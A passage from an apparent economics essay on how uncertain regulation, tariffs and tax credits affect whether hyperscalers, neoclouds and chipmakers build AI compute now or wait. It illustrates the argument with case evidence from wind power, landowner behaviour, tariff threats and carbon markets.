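Nishball and colleagues model a neocloud that rents out a current Blackwell chip on one-year contracts, starting at $6.75 an hour. They expect the hourly rent to average slightly more than $4.00 over six years, compared with about $4.00 for a customer who fixes the price for the whole period. That average implies that rents fall by roughly a fifth each year, close to the average yearly fall of 22% for the oldest chips in Sarı's data.

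Suppose the servers in a delayed campus earn a fifth less, while the building and power connection keep their value. Servers make up about 58% of the cost, so the campus loses about 12% of its value, just above the 10% at which the company stops waiting. Including the missed first-year income, waiting costs about 20% a year.

The estimate assumes that servers cost the same next year. If their price also fell by a fifth, the delayed campus would cost $8.8 billion instead of $10 billion, and waiting would again be better, by about $0.4 billion. But in early 2026 memory prices soared, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Companies that had put off buying servers had to pay more. Unsold servers could now push prices down and make waiting cheaper.

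The cost of waiting also depends on how long the chips keep earning. If rents fall by a fifth a year and money is discounted at 10%, the first year brings in about a third of the value of six years' rent. A lost first year would matter less if the chip earned steadily for longer. SemiAnalysis found some H100 contracts running through 2028, six years after the chip's release. That is evidence for the six-year life Alphabet uses in its accounts and against Burry's view that such lives are too long, although customers signed those contracts during a shortage.

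Executives' statements also suggest a high cost of waiting, but they include no estimate of it. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, and that the company could use any excess capacity elsewhere in its business. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that underinvesting was the greater risk. Both were defending very large budgets to investors, so their statements deserve less weight than the prices customers pay.

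A reasonable estimate is therefore that waiting costs a hyperscaler about 20% of a project's value a year, perhaps 10% if hardware prices fall along with rents and 30% if a delay also loses customers. With a 20% cost of waiting and 20% volatility, the formula implies that a project should go ahead once it is worth 1.12 times its cost, compared with 2.0 times in Pindyck's example.

### Builders who can wait, and builders who must

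Chip and memory makers probably lose less by waiting than hyperscalers do. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for some memory chips in early 2026 were four to five times those of a year earlier. But a factory started in response would open around 2029, too late to benefit from those prices. By waiting a year, its owner loses a year of income from a plant that lasts much longer than a server.

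There are also few leading chipmakers, so each faces less risk of a rival moving first. A chipmaker that expands also lowers the price of the chips it already sells. If these factors put chipmakers' cost of waiting nearer 10%, a chip factory would have to be worth 1.29 times its cost at 20% volatility, and twice its cost at 40%, to justify building now. An unsettled tariff or export rule could then delay a chip factory but have little effect on the data center that uses its chips.

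Lenders often decide whether a neocloud can build. Nishball and colleagues found that lenders wanted a customer contract or guarantee from a company with a strong credit rating, usually for five years. CoreWeave, one of the leading neoclouds, paid about 5.9% on a loan backed by Meta but about 10% on its unsecured bonds. In Nishball and colleagues' model, a similar increase in borrowing costs cuts a neocloud's pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%. By mid-2026, they saw financing as one of the biggest obstacles to building AI compute for customers other than hyperscalers and large AI developers.

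An unsettled rule makes borrowing harder. A lender earns the same interest whether the campus turns out to be worth $16 billion or $100 billion, so it has good reason to focus on the strict version of the rule. Banks typically want a project's cash flow to be at least 1.3 times its debt payments, which means the cash flow can fall by 23% and still cover them. If the rule could reduce cash flow by more than that, the lender may refuse, even if the owner is willing to take the risk.

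Some companies can pay to avoid this wait. Nvidia now guarantees some neoclouds a minimum income for six years and takes part of any rent above the minimum. Nishball and colleagues calculate that a neocloud renting on one-year contracts earns about 25% a year with the guarantee and 41% without it, but they add that the 41% is not available because there would be no project without the guarantee. If the neocloud has to rely on the guarantee, its return is about zero, but it can still repay the lender.

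Under a long take-or-pay contract, a hyperscaler pays a developer for capacity even if it doesn't use it, so the hyperscaler bears the risk that a safety rule or a weak market will reduce its need for chips. The developer can go ahead, but only once the hyperscaler has decided not to wait. Counting the developer's project and the hyperscaler's commitment as separate responses to uncertainty would therefore count the same decision twice.

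### Do companies in a race ignore risk?

A skeptic could say that hyperscalers don't consider waiting, because they are in a race and would build whatever the rules are. If that is true, regulatory uncertainty has no effect on them, and neither the 20% estimate nor the threshold formula explains their decisions.

The two explanations predict different responses to bad news. Suppose a delay reduces the campus's value by 15%. Waiting is then worth $1.64 billion and building now is worth $2 billion, so a company that weighs its options builds. If the strict version becomes harsher and would leave the campus worth $7 billion instead of $8 billion, building now is worth only $1.5 billion, so the company waits. A company that ignored risk would build in both cases.

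Companies do respond to bad commercial news. When server prices jumped in early 2026, SemiAnalysis found some operators slowing or abandoning projects. Anthropic's returned chips are another example. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, found that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending the fastest (quoted in Phillips, 2026, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*). Hyperscalers also limit their exposure. Meta, for example, leases data centers that it only partly owns.

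There is also some evidence of overconfidence. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, in The Information, cites brokers who said several startups had signed up for more servers than they could use and were quietly looking for other tenants. This could be recklessness, but a company that made a sensible bet on rising demand would also have spare servers if demand disappointed. Most of these examples involve smaller companies. The four largest hyperscalers raised their combined spending plans during 2026, which we would expect from either overconfidence or a sensible bet when waiting costs about 20% a year.

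Thin profits don't prove that builders are ignoring risk either. Competition can lead rivals who each reason correctly about risk to build too much, until projects are barely profitable. All of them may regret it if demand falls or a strict rule passes.

The weaker market of late 2026 should be a better test. If the cost of waiting falls from 20% to 10%, the formula's required value rises from 1.46 to 2.0 times cost at 40% volatility. Companies that weigh building now against waiting would then be more sensitive to unsettled rules, even if no government changed anything.

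## When an unsettled rule makes firms build sooner

In the case discussed so far, the strict version of the rule hurts a campus whether the company built it before or after the vote, so waiting protects the company. But the effect of many rules depends on when a company invests. A company that has already imported its servers doesn't pay a new tariff on them, and a tax credit goes to companies that invest while it lasts. A company that expects worse terms for later projects has a reason to build sooner.

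### Taxes that change in jumps

Hassett and Metcalf asked whether uncertainty about taxes delays investment the way uncertainty about prices does. In the standard model, a high price today doesn't make a fall tomorrow more likely. But taxes change in occasional large jumps, so a company with an unusually generous tax credit can guess that the next change will reduce it.

An unpredictable tax credit can lead a company to build a campus that it would never build under a steady credit with the same average. Suppose a campus costs $10 billion and is worth $8.8 billion to the company. If a tax credit always refunds 10% of the cost, the campus costs $9 billion and the company never builds it. Now suppose the credit switches between zero and 20% at unpredictable times, still averaging 10%. While it is at 20%, the campus costs $8 billion, and the company builds at once because the credit cannot rise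 and may disappear.

The same policy delays other projects. Building a campus worth $12 billion earns the company $2 billion even without a credit. But if the 20% credit has an even chance of returning within a year, waiting is worth $2.73 billion, so the company waits. The overall result depends on which kind of project is more common and how likely companies think a policy change is. In Hassett and Metcalf's simulations, more uncertainty reduced total investment when taxes fluctuated like prices, but could increase it when taxes changed in jumps.

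The firm in Stokey's model instead stops investing until it learns how a one-time tax change will turn out. That tax falls on income from old and new projects alike, so the firm can't escape it by building early, whereas a company that has collected a tax credit normally keeps it.

### When existing campuses are exempt

Grandfathering means exempting what already exists from a new rule. In the original example, a campus that costs $10 billion to build is worth $16 billion under the lenient version of the rule and $8 billion under the strict version. Suppose the strict version will apply only to campuses started after it passes. A campus started today is worth $16 billion either way, so building now gains $6 billion. Waiting is still worth $2.73 billion, so the company builds now.

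The company would also have built at once if nobody had proposed a rule, since $6 billion now is better than $6 billion next year. The threat changes the timing only for a company that has another reason to wait. Suppose falling server prices will cut the cost of the campus to $8.8 billion next year. Without a proposed rule, waiting is worth (16 − 8.8) / 1.10 = $6.5 billion, so the company waits. With the threat, waiting is worth half as much, so the company builds now and pays $1.2 billion extra to avoid the risk.

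A firm can do better by building now even if it isn't sure of getting the exemption. If there is a probability p that the strict version of the rule exempts existing campuses, building now has an expected gain of 2 + 4p billion dollars. That exceeds the $2.73 billion expected from waiting once p is above about 18%. A government that wants to prevent a rush therefore has to rule out an exemption almost completely, for instance by backdating the rule.

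Congress backdated one such change when its 1986 tax reform repealed a credit for new investment, effective January 1 of that year. Companies had good reason to expect a change, because Congress had changed investment incentives in 16 different years between 1953 and 1985. Auerbach and Hines (1988), in *Investment Tax Incentives and Frequent Tax Reforms*, estimate that by 1986 investors were so sure of a cut that investing immediately looked extremely attractive, although those counting on the credit turned out to be too late. The estimate comes from a model and does not show whether companies actually invested sooner.

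It also holds only if companies can speed up investment cheaply. When Auerbach and Hines assumed costs of rapid adjustment close to those in some earlier studies, expected tax changes hardly mattered. Adjustment costs vary widely across AI compute. A company can order servers a few months early if its supplier has stock, but a chipmaker can't do much to speed up delivery of a machine with a waiting list of a year or more.

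### A tariff that may come and a tariff that may go

Companies pay a tariff once, on import, so equipment they have already imported is exempt without any special clause. Suppose the campus is certain to be worth $12 billion and costs $10 billion. Servers make up about $6.25 billion of the cost, a share between the 58% in Bernstein's figures and the 65% in Alphabet's accounts. A 25% tariff on servers would add $1.56 billion to the cost and cut the gain from building to $0.44 billion.

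If next year's tariff is equally likely to be 25% or zero, waiting is worth

(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.44) / 1.10 = $1.11 billion

Whether that is better than building now depends on today's tariff:

| Tariff today | Tariff next year | Build now | Wait a year | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $2.00 billion | $1.82 billion | Build |
| None | Even chance of 25% | $2.00 billion | $1.11 billion | Build |
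| 25% | 25% | $0.44 billion | $0.40 billion | Build |
| 25% | Even chance of repeal | $0.44 billion | $1.11 billion | Wait |

The threat of a tariff raises the cost of delay from $0.18 billion to $0.89 billion. The possibility of repeal makes the company pause, and a 3% chance would be enough. But if a year's delay also made the campus worth 10% less, waiting for a possible repeal would be worth only $0.36 billion, and the company would pay the tariff and build.

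In this example, the company is reacting to the expected change in cost, and uncertainty about the tariff makes no difference. If the company knew that next year's tariff would be exactly 12.5%, waiting would still be worth $1.11 billion. Uncertainty matters only if the company would drop the project under one of the possible outcomes, and then it makes waiting more valuable. So a rush to beat a tariff is weak evidence that uncertainty itself speeds up building.

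How a company responds to a possible rule change therefore depends on whether the change will apply to past investment or only future investment, and on whether it will make building more or less expensive.

| Possible change | Applies only to future investment | Applies to past investment too |
|---|---|---|
| Costs rise | Build sooner | Wait, if the change could make the project a mistake |
| Costs fall | Wait | No reason to wait |

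Auerbach and Hines give a further reason for companies to hold back when they expect a generous credit. The construction that follows the credit will compete with anything they build today. A rule that stopped new campuses but spared existing ones should instead raise the income of the existing ones.

Front-running means buying or building early, before an expected rule change takes effect. Companies imported servers ahead of tariffs, chipmakers hurried to start factories before a US tax credit expired, and Chinese buyers stockpiled chips ahead of export controls. The best long-run evidence comes from other industries.

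### Wind farms and expiring credits

Since 1992 the United States has given wind farms a tax credit for each unit of electricity they produce in their first ten years. Congress usually approved it for only a few years at a time, and it lapsed at the end of 1999, 2001 and 2003. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Subsidizing in Spurts*, investment generally rose in the 12 months before a real or threatened expiry and fell afterwards. In *Impact of public policy uncertainty on renewable energy investment*, Barradale (2010) argues that the slumps do not substantiate the common view that wind power could not survive without the credit.

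Chen (2024), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, estimated what wind developers would have done if they had been sure the credit would be renewed. A developer with a grid connection could build at once and secure the credit, or wait for better and cheaper turbines. Chen's estimates imply that in 2011 developers saw only about a 30% chance of renewal, which largely explains that year's spike in investment. Certainty would have cut the number of new projects by 52.7% in 2011 and raised it by an average of 24.1% a year from 2012 to 2018. The delayed wind farms would have been built about three and a half years later.

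Nobody recorded what developers believed, so Chen had to infer it. Chen used later years, when the government had committed to the credit in advance and building was smoother, as a baseline, and attributed any departure from it in earlier deadline years to doubt about renewal. The estimate of doubt would therefore include the effect of anything else unusual about 2011 that the model doesn't cover.

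The industry has since faced a deadline with no renewal after it. The credits were due to last until 2032, but Congress cut them short in July 2025. Wind farms that began physical construction before July 4, 2026 have until the end of 2030 to start operating, according to Wood Mackenzie's *US wind growth is becoming a race against the clock*. Those that missed that date must be operating by the end of 2027.

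Wind turbine orders at first fell, dropping 50% in the first half of 2025 to their lowest level since 2020. The American Clean Power Association (2025), the industry's trade group, blamed regulatory uncertainty. Developers probably couldn't tell which projects would still qualify. Then the Treasury confirmed what counted as starting construction. In response, Wood Mackenzie and the American Clean Power Association's *US wind energy monitor Q3 2025* (2025) raised its forecast for new onshore wind farms by 7%, with most of the growth coming by 2027.

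Wood Mackenzie reported 1.1 gigawatts of firm orders in the first quarter of 2026, five times the figure a year earlier. That comparison overstates the rush, because the earlier quarter fell in the slump, and developers had ordered about 2 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2025. Orders reached a three-year high in the last quarter before the deadline, which is a clearer sign of the rush. Even then, the deadline wasn't the only cause. Marketplace's *Wind energy projects boom as developers race to meet shorter deadlines* (2026) also credits growing electricity demand from AI data centers.

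Groom (2026) reports in *Trump clean energy tax credit cutoff drives project rush* that solar developers secured credits for more than 200 gigawatts of projects, nearly enough to double the country's solar capacity. They could qualify by starting work on a site, buying key equipment or spending part of the budget, and then had four years to finish. Many still had no buyer for their power. A developer without a buyer, like the campus owner who spends $0.4 billion on land and permits, has bought an option to build and may never use it, so counting every qualifying project as construction would overstate the rush.

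### Landowners who cut first

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 restricts what owners may do with land where a protected species lives, but not with land that is merely suitable for it. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in mature pines, so an owner of old pine forest in North Carolina could avoid the restrictions by felling the trees before the bird moved in.

In the model of Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, an owner cuts early if

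p × (B − A) > C

Here p is the probability that the birds arrive and officials find them, B is the value of the timber, A is what the restricted land would still earn, and C is the cost of cutting before the best time. Bernanke's condition for waiting also multiplies the probability of bad news by its size. But the landowner can escape the bad news by acting, so a larger threat leads to earlier cutting. Protecting a single colony could cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber.

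Lueck and Michael used government surveys of 1,199 private forest plots, taken in the mid-1980s and again around 1990, and counted the known woodpecker colonies near each plot. The same law applied everywhere, but it was more likely to restrict owners near the birds. After adjusting for the age, value and type of the trees, they found that an owner's chance of harvesting a 50-year-old stand during the period was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171. On average, owners near many colonies cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger than owners near few.

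Most owners probably didn't cut their trees any earlier. Lueck and Michael point out that if just 10% of owners cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average harvest age would fall by three years. Their estimate was also too imprecise to be statistically significant when they counted only colonies within five miles, possibly because the law already barred some of those owners from cutting.

A follow-up by Lueck and Michael (2004) found little sign of early cutting in data from the 1990s. The threat had shrunk by then. Federal officials drafted guidelines in 1992 that halved the area an owner had to protect, and from 1995 they promised owners who looked after a base population of birds that they would face no further restrictions. The timing fits the theory but doesn't prove that the milder rules ended the early cutting.

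Other landowners have also acted before expected restrictions could take effect. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) found in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* that the prospect of habitat protection sped up land development by roughly a year. After North Carolina proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount in a few months of 1999, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite.

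### More building, or the same building sooner

In the tariff example, the company builds its campus whatever happens, so the threat affects only the date. Grandfathering can also increase how much gets built. If the lenient version passes, the company would have built the campus anyway, and the rush only brought it forward by a year. If the strict version passes, the company would never have built the campus without the rush. With even odds, the rush has a 50% chance of adding a campus and a 50% chance of only moving one forward.

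For wind power, uncertainty mostly changed when projects were built. Chen finds that certainty about the credit's renewal would have left the total number of projects over 11 years roughly the same. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Renewable Electricity* (2012) warned that faster building would probably reduce later demand, since state requirements for renewable power create a limited amount of it. But Congress kept renewing the credit in those years. Chen estimates that about 22% of wind farms would have made no profit without the credit, so if Congress had ended it, the rush would have included some projects that developers would otherwise never have built. The same may be true of projects that beat the 2026 deadline. Groom cites a forecast that new large-scale solar capacity will shrink in the early 2030s, though rising electricity prices could keep some later projects profitable.

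Rushing has drawbacks even when it changes only the timing of projects. Developers who hurried bought older turbines, and Chen estimates that certainty would have given the country 6.3% more wind capacity from about the same number of projects. A company that buys servers early to avoid a tariff may similarly get an older generation of chips. Lueck and Michael roughly estimate that felling trees a few decades early in North Carolina removed enough old forest for 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies.

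Front-running can also distort estimates of a rule's effect that compare investment before and after it. Suppose companies would normally build 100 campuses a year, but a pending rule leads them to move 20 from next year to this year. Construction then appears to fall by a third, from 120 to 80, although the two-year total is still 200.

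## How much policy uncertainty has cut investment in measured cases

In theory, an unsettled rule can delay a data center campus, speed it up or make no difference, so the size and direction of the effect have to be measured. Researchers have looked for it in company accounts, trade records, oil fields and power plants. *Corporate Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Campello and Kankanhalli, 2022) reviews this work and reports a consensus that uncertainty leads firms to cut spending on fixed assets.

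Estimates of how much policy uncertainty cuts investment range from about 1% of a country's business investment, for a year of tariff threats, to about two-thirds of the expected growth in renewable energy projects, in states that had repealed an earlier energy law. The large estimates are for projects that depend on one law for their income. They also tend to include some of the effect of lower expected income, as well as uncertainty, because a law that may disappear is worth less on average.

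### An index built from newspapers

Policy uncertainty has no price and isn't recorded in company accounts, so researchers measure it indirectly. Baker, Bloom and Davis, in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, built an index from newspaper articles. Jirasavetakul and Spilimbergo (2018) applied the same method to Turkey in *Economic Policy Uncertainty in Turkey*. They searched news archives for articles that contained a word about the economy, a word about policy (such as the name of the central bank) and a word about uncertainty. They divided each month's count by a measure of all the articles published, because newspapers print more in some months than in others, and then rescaled the series to average 100.

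Suppose newspapers print 50,000 articles in a month and 400 of them, or 0.8%, contain all three kinds of word. If the long-run average share is 0.5%, the index is 160.

The American version that later researchers used also counts tax laws about to expire and measures how much economic forecasters disagree. To check the newspaper search, Baker and his co-authors had people read 12,000 articles. The index rises sharply around close presidential elections, the September 11 attacks, the failure of Lehman Brothers in 2008 and the 2011 fight over the US debt ceiling. Some of these events were bad news in themselves, and Lehman's failure would have cut investment even without any uncertainty about policy.

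The index also combines all kinds of policy, so arguments over health care raise it as much as arguments over chip tariffs, though only the tariffs matter to a data center builder. Baker and his co-authors partly addressed this by comparing industries, and found that uncertainty reduced investment and employment in those most sensitive to policy, such as defense, health care and infrastructure.

### American companies since the financial crisis

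*Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment* (Gulen and Ion, 2016) compares an index of economic policy uncertainty with the capital spending of individual US firms. It estimates that quarterly investment falls by about 8.7% on average when the index doubles, according to Purdue University's *Research examines negative impact of economic policy uncertainty* (2017). At that average, a company that would have spent $100 million in a quarter spends about $91 million.

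The effect grew over the next four or five quarters and lasted up to eight. It was significantly stronger at firms whose investments were harder to reverse, as the theory of waiting predicts, and at firms that depended on government spending. Firms made up for postponed projects once the uncertainty passed, but the rebound took two to three years. Firms in Stokey's model also postpone projects and build them later, but they catch up much faster. A rebound after a recession would look similar whatever had caused the slump.

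During the 2008–09 financial crisis, the policy uncertainty index nearly tripled and corporate investment fell by 32%. Gulen attributes up to a third of that fall to policy uncertainty, leaving the rest to falling demand, scarce credit and other causes.

Governments are also most likely to change policy unpredictably during recessions. A recession can therefore raise the uncertainty index, and in a simple comparison, damage done by the recession would look like an effect of uncertainty. Gulen and Ion tried to solve this with an instrument, a variable that affects investment only through uncertainty. They chose political polarization, reasoning that divided parties make policy harder to predict. But Jirasavetakul and Spilimbergo note that later research found that polarization itself responds to economic conditions, which undermines the method.

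Jirasavetakul and Spilimbergo instead compared Turkish industries, because a recession hits all industries at once, while uncertainty should do the most harm where firms can't undo their investments. They found that a rise in the uncertainty index lowered investment and borrowing in those industries. This comparison deals with much of the recession problem, but it doesn't separate uncertainty from an expected rise in costs, which might also do the most harm to firms that can't sell their equipment.

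### A wider spread or a worse average

To isolate the effect of uncertainty, a researcher needs a case where the range of possible rules widens but their average cost stays the same, as with the bakers' even chance of no levy or a $2,000 one. Economists call this a mean-preserving spread. Governments seldom create such a case, and Campello and Kankanhalli point out that investment falls whether the average gets worse or the spread widens.

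Studying elections only partly isolates the effect of uncertainty on investment. Election dates often don't depend on the state of the economy, which helps separate the effect of uncertainty from that of a recession. But when a candidate who plans to raise taxes might win, companies also expect to pay more tax, which could itself reduce investment.

Campello and Kankanhalli suggest looking at other decisions alongside investment. Selling a factory is also hard to reverse, so a company facing more uncertainty should put off sales as well as purchases, while one that only expects lower profits should sell more. In their model, firms can't postpone a research and development (R&D) project but can stop it partway, so more uncertainty makes starting one more attractive.

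| What changed | New buildings | Sales of old assets | R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profits fell | Fewer | More | Less |
| Only the spread widened | Fewer | Fewer | More |

A cloud company that stops building and starts selling sites probably expects its business to get worse, but if it stops building and keeps every site, uncertainty is a better explanation.

### Tariff threats in 2018

Tariffs are easier to study than most policy because a tariff is a single number. In *The economic effects of trade policy uncertainty*, Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues (2019) measured each company's concern about tariffs by counting how often words like "tariff" occurred together with words like "uncertain" or "risk" in transcripts of its quarterly earnings calls. Their main sample covers 1,482 listed companies in agriculture, mining and manufacturing from 2015 to 2018.

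Caldara and colleagues compared companies within the same quarter, allowing for each one's cash, market value and recent growth. At first there was almost no difference between companies that mentioned trade uncertainty and those that didn't. A year later, the companies that had mentioned it had about 2% less capital, meaning plants and equipment. Their figures imply that American businesses invest about a tenth of the value of their capital each year, so a 2% gap is about a fifth of a year's investment.

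The national effect was much smaller because few companies were worried. The share that mentioned trade uncertainty rose from 2.8% in 2017 to 13.2% in 2018. To scale up, Caldara and colleagues multiplied this 10.4-point rise by the 2.14% loss of capital at each worried company, and by the 43% of listed companies' assets that these three sectors held:

0.104 × 2.14% × 0.43 = 0.096%

That share of the nation's $24 trillion of business capital comes to about $23 billion, or roughly 1% of a year's investment. The calculation leaves out knock-on effects, such as lost orders at a worried company's suppliers. A separate estimate based on national data since 1960 includes them and puts the fall in investment at 1–2%, lasting about a year.

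Federal Reserve staff estimated the same 1–2% in a September 2018 memo, but they found little sign of an effect up to that point. Their plausible range included zero as well as much larger effects. Caldara and his co-authors also worked at the Federal Reserve, so the agreement is weaker support than an unconnected team's would be.

Caldara and colleagues compared industries to separate the effect of trade uncertainty from the effect of the 2018 tariff increases. Investment growth slowed most in industries where talk of trade uncertainty had increased most. The share of an industry's costs that fell under new tariffs made no measurable difference.

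This measure doesn't fully isolate uncertainty, because its search words include "risk" and "danger", and a manager who calls tariffs a risk may simply expect to pay them. Caldara and colleagues also built a measure from the volatility of actual tariff rates, which comes closer to measuring uncertainty alone and points to a similar fall in investment. But it hardly moved in 2017 and 2018, because it doesn't reflect tariffs that a government has threatened but not yet imposed.

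### Why the AI boom hides the effect of newer tariffs

US tariff policy has been much more volatile since 2025 than it was in 2018, but total investment is a poor measure of the effect. The four largest hyperscalers planned to spend $310–330 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. A repeat of the 2018 effect would reduce investment by about $23–47 billion, based on the size of the economy in 2018. Growth in AI spending could therefore hide even sharp cuts that tariff uncertainty caused at companies outside AI.

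An estimate for these years therefore has to either leave out AI investment or compare companies with one another. Caldara and colleagues' main sample would exclude the hyperscalers, because it has no service or retail companies. It would still include chipmakers that own factories, such as Intel and Micron, and an AI boom could raise their investment even while they worried about tariffs. Adding all other sectors to the 2018 analysis gave similar but less precise results.

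The estimate also may not apply to AI companies, because it leaves them out. Even if tariff uncertainty cut investment by 2% among makers of furniture and farm machinery, its effect on data centers could be close to zero, because those manufacturers lose much less by waiting than data center builders do.

### A threat that ended in 2001

From 1980, the United States charged its normal low tariffs on Chinese goods, but only under a temporary status. During the 1990s Congress voted every year on whether to withdraw that status, and the House of Representatives voted to do so three times. In 2000 the average tariff was 4%, and it would have risen to 31% if China had lost the status. China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, and the United States made the status permanent. The tariffs that Chinese exporters paid barely changed, but they no longer faced the threat of losing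 the low rates in the annual vote.

Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, used this episode to study the effect of a threatened tariff increase when the tariff itself didn't change. Across thousands of products, they found that Chinese exports to the United States grew faster from 2000 to 2005 in industries where the threatened increase had been larger. This held only in industries where companies have to spend money they can't recover to enter a foreign market, such as money spent finding buyers. The pattern remained after they accounted for changes in American demand and Chinese supply.

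"Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare" (Handley and Limão, 2017) estimates that ending the threat of higher US tariffs on Chinese goods raised China's exports to the United States by 32 log points, or about 38%, which is roughly a third of their growth from 2000 to 2005.

Handley and Limão also separate the effect of removing uncertainty from the effect of lowering the expected tariff. If exporters had seen a 10% chance of losing the low tariff, for example, their expected tariff would have been 6.7%, so a permanent 4% tariff would have both removed the uncertainty and lowered the average. They use a model to calculate how trade would have changed if the United States had instead fixed the tariff at its expected average. They find that removing the uncertainty alone explains a large fraction of the growth in trade, and that the cut below the average explains the rest.

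The accuracy of the split depends on a model that has to infer how likely exporters thought the threat was. The study also measures exports rather than capital spending, which may respond differently. The study is still strong evidence that a threat can hold back business for years without anyone carrying it out.

### When the spread can be measured or assigned

Oil futures prices show roughly what price traders expect, and options on those futures show how widely they think it could vary. In *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, Kellogg (2014) compared this expected volatility with drilling in Texas. Drilling responded to changes in expected volatility about as strongly as the theory of irreversible investment predicts. Options prices explained companies' decisions better than past price swings did, which suggests that the companies were looking ahead. Kellogg also calculated that ignoring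 changes in volatility would have cost them a significant amount of money.

This is good evidence that companies weigh the value of waiting much as the theory describes. But oil prices move every day, while a rule may change once on a known date. An oil company that waits can also usually extract the same oil later, so it loses less than a data center owner whose customers may go elsewhere.

The closest equivalent in regulation is the EU's carbon market, in which power stations and factories must buy a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. Permit prices depend heavily on political decisions, and traders buy options on them. The volatility those options implied ranged from about 30% to 83% between 2014 and 2023, then fell to about 26% by the end of 2025. Even so, Dolls, Link and colleagues argue in *When Do Firms Invest Green?* (2026) that past prices can't separate the effect of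 the price level on investment from the effect of volatility, because prices were low before 2018 and both high and volatile after 2021.

In a February 2026 experiment, Dolls and colleagues asked 830 German manufacturers to judge five hypothetical projects each, all of which would cut the firm's emissions and save energy. A higher carbon price makes such projects more profitable. Each project had a randomly chosen expected carbon price between €50 and €200 a ton and a separately randomized range around that price, from zero to plus or minus 100%. Firms scored their willingness to invest from −5 to +5.

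Each extra €10 on the expected price raised the average score by about 0.09 points. Widening the range of possible prices from zero to plus or minus 100% lowered the score by as much as raising the price from €50 to €175 increased it. Dolls and colleagues calculate that one percentage point of uncertainty cancels the effect of about €1.40 of expected price. By that measure, a firm that would invest at a guaranteed price of €100 would need an expected price of about €135 if the actual price could turn out 25% higher or lower.

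Because both numbers were assigned at random, this study separates the effect of uncertainty from the effect of the price level more cleanly than any of the others. But the firms spent no money. A manager can react strongly to a range printed next to a price in a questionnaire, then give it less attention when a real project has customers waiting. The scores also can't be converted into euros of investment.

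Firms that considered climate policy credible scored projects 1.35 points higher than firms that didn't, a gap larger than the whole effect of price. However, the experiment did not assign this belief at random, and firms that trust climate policy may already have been more interested in green projects.

### Power plants and laws that might not last

Wind and solar farms are probably the closest match to data centers in this research, because they are expensive, fixed in place and subject to state law. Fabrizio (2013), in *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment*, studied state laws that require electricity suppliers to get a certain share of their power from renewable sources. Many states passed similar laws but saw very different amounts of construction, which Fabrizio attributes to developers trusting some states more than others.

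Fabrizio measured trust in a state's policies by whether the state had repealed an unrelated law that opened its electricity industry to competition. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed such laws, and eight later repealed them. A developer might reasonably suspect that a state that had reversed one energy law would reverse another.

*Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio 2011), an earlier presentation of the research, gave preliminary figures for plants that opened between 1990 and 2010. In states that had not repealed the earlier reform, average yearly additions of renewable capacity rose by 176 megawatts after the renewable energy law, from 28 to 204. In states that had repealed it, they rose by 63 megawatts, from 45 to 108, a 64% smaller increase.

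In states that repealed their laws, investment responded about nine-tenths less to the state's own law than it did in other states. But developers can also sell power to meet neighboring states' requirements, and that demand drew about as much investment in the repealing states as elsewhere. This makes it less likely that the repealing states are just worse places to build.

Even so, the comparison rests on only eight repeals, and it can't separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of lower expected income. If developers see a one-in-three chance that a law will disappear, they expect a third less income from it on average, and a certain law that was a third less generous would also have attracted fewer projects. Fabrizio's figures probably also overstate the effect on data centers, because many renewable plants would have had no buyers without the law, whereas AI companies want computing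 power whatever a state decides.

The evidence from Germany is similarly ambiguous. Frankfurt School researchers (2026) compared German firms' investment before and after a court ruling that, in their view, damaged the government's credibility on climate policy. The green share of the firms' capital spending fell from 16% to 10.4%, while their other spending held up and they could still raise money. The researchers attribute the drop to doubts about whether policy would last. But a ruling that makes public support less reliable also lowers the amount of support a firm expects to receive.

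In a 2017 German survey, 9.1% of companies said they had postponed investment because of energy policy, and the share was 36.2% among companies with annual revenue above €50 million. Only 2.2% planned to invest more abroad as a result, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Energy policy uncertainty delays some companies’ investments in Germany* (2017). This suggests that most of the delayed projects stayed in Germany, although companies may overstate delays in a survey because they hope to change the policy.

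### Companies that built anyway

Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht (2009), in *Regulatory Uncertainty*, studied companies that produced 80% of Germany's electricity while the rules of the EU carbon market were still unsettled. They found that the companies did not necessarily postpone investment. Their motives for investing were to secure resources that gave them a competitive advantage, to make use of other resources they already had, and to relieve outside pressure, for instance from governments or the public.

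Two of these motives apply directly to hyperscalers, which compete for sites with power and already have customers and software that would use a new data center. But Hoffmann and colleagues used case studies, which can show why a company went ahead but not how much more it would have built under settled rules. Their result is therefore compatible with uncertainty having a moderate effect on investment.

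Fleten and Ullrich (2025), in *Sequential Investment Under Uncertainty*, followed 411 groups of proposed generators from 2008 to 2023 in PJM, the electricity grid region with the most data centers, which includes northern Virginia. Every year, developers report when they expect each generator to open. Fleten and Ullrich used the spread of the delays as a measure of uncertainty, because developers could not know what to expect if some projects were on time and others were years late. They calculated the measure from projects in other states so that the generators they were studying would not influence it.

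When uncertainty was higher, planned fossil-fuel plants were more likely to start construction the following year. This link was weaker for renewable plants. Fleten and Ullrich suggest that most of the fossil-fuel plants were gas turbines, which owners can run when electricity is expensive and switch off when it is cheap, so wider price swings make them more valuable. A data center has some of this flexibility because its owner can rent it to different customers, but the owner can't profit from switching it off.

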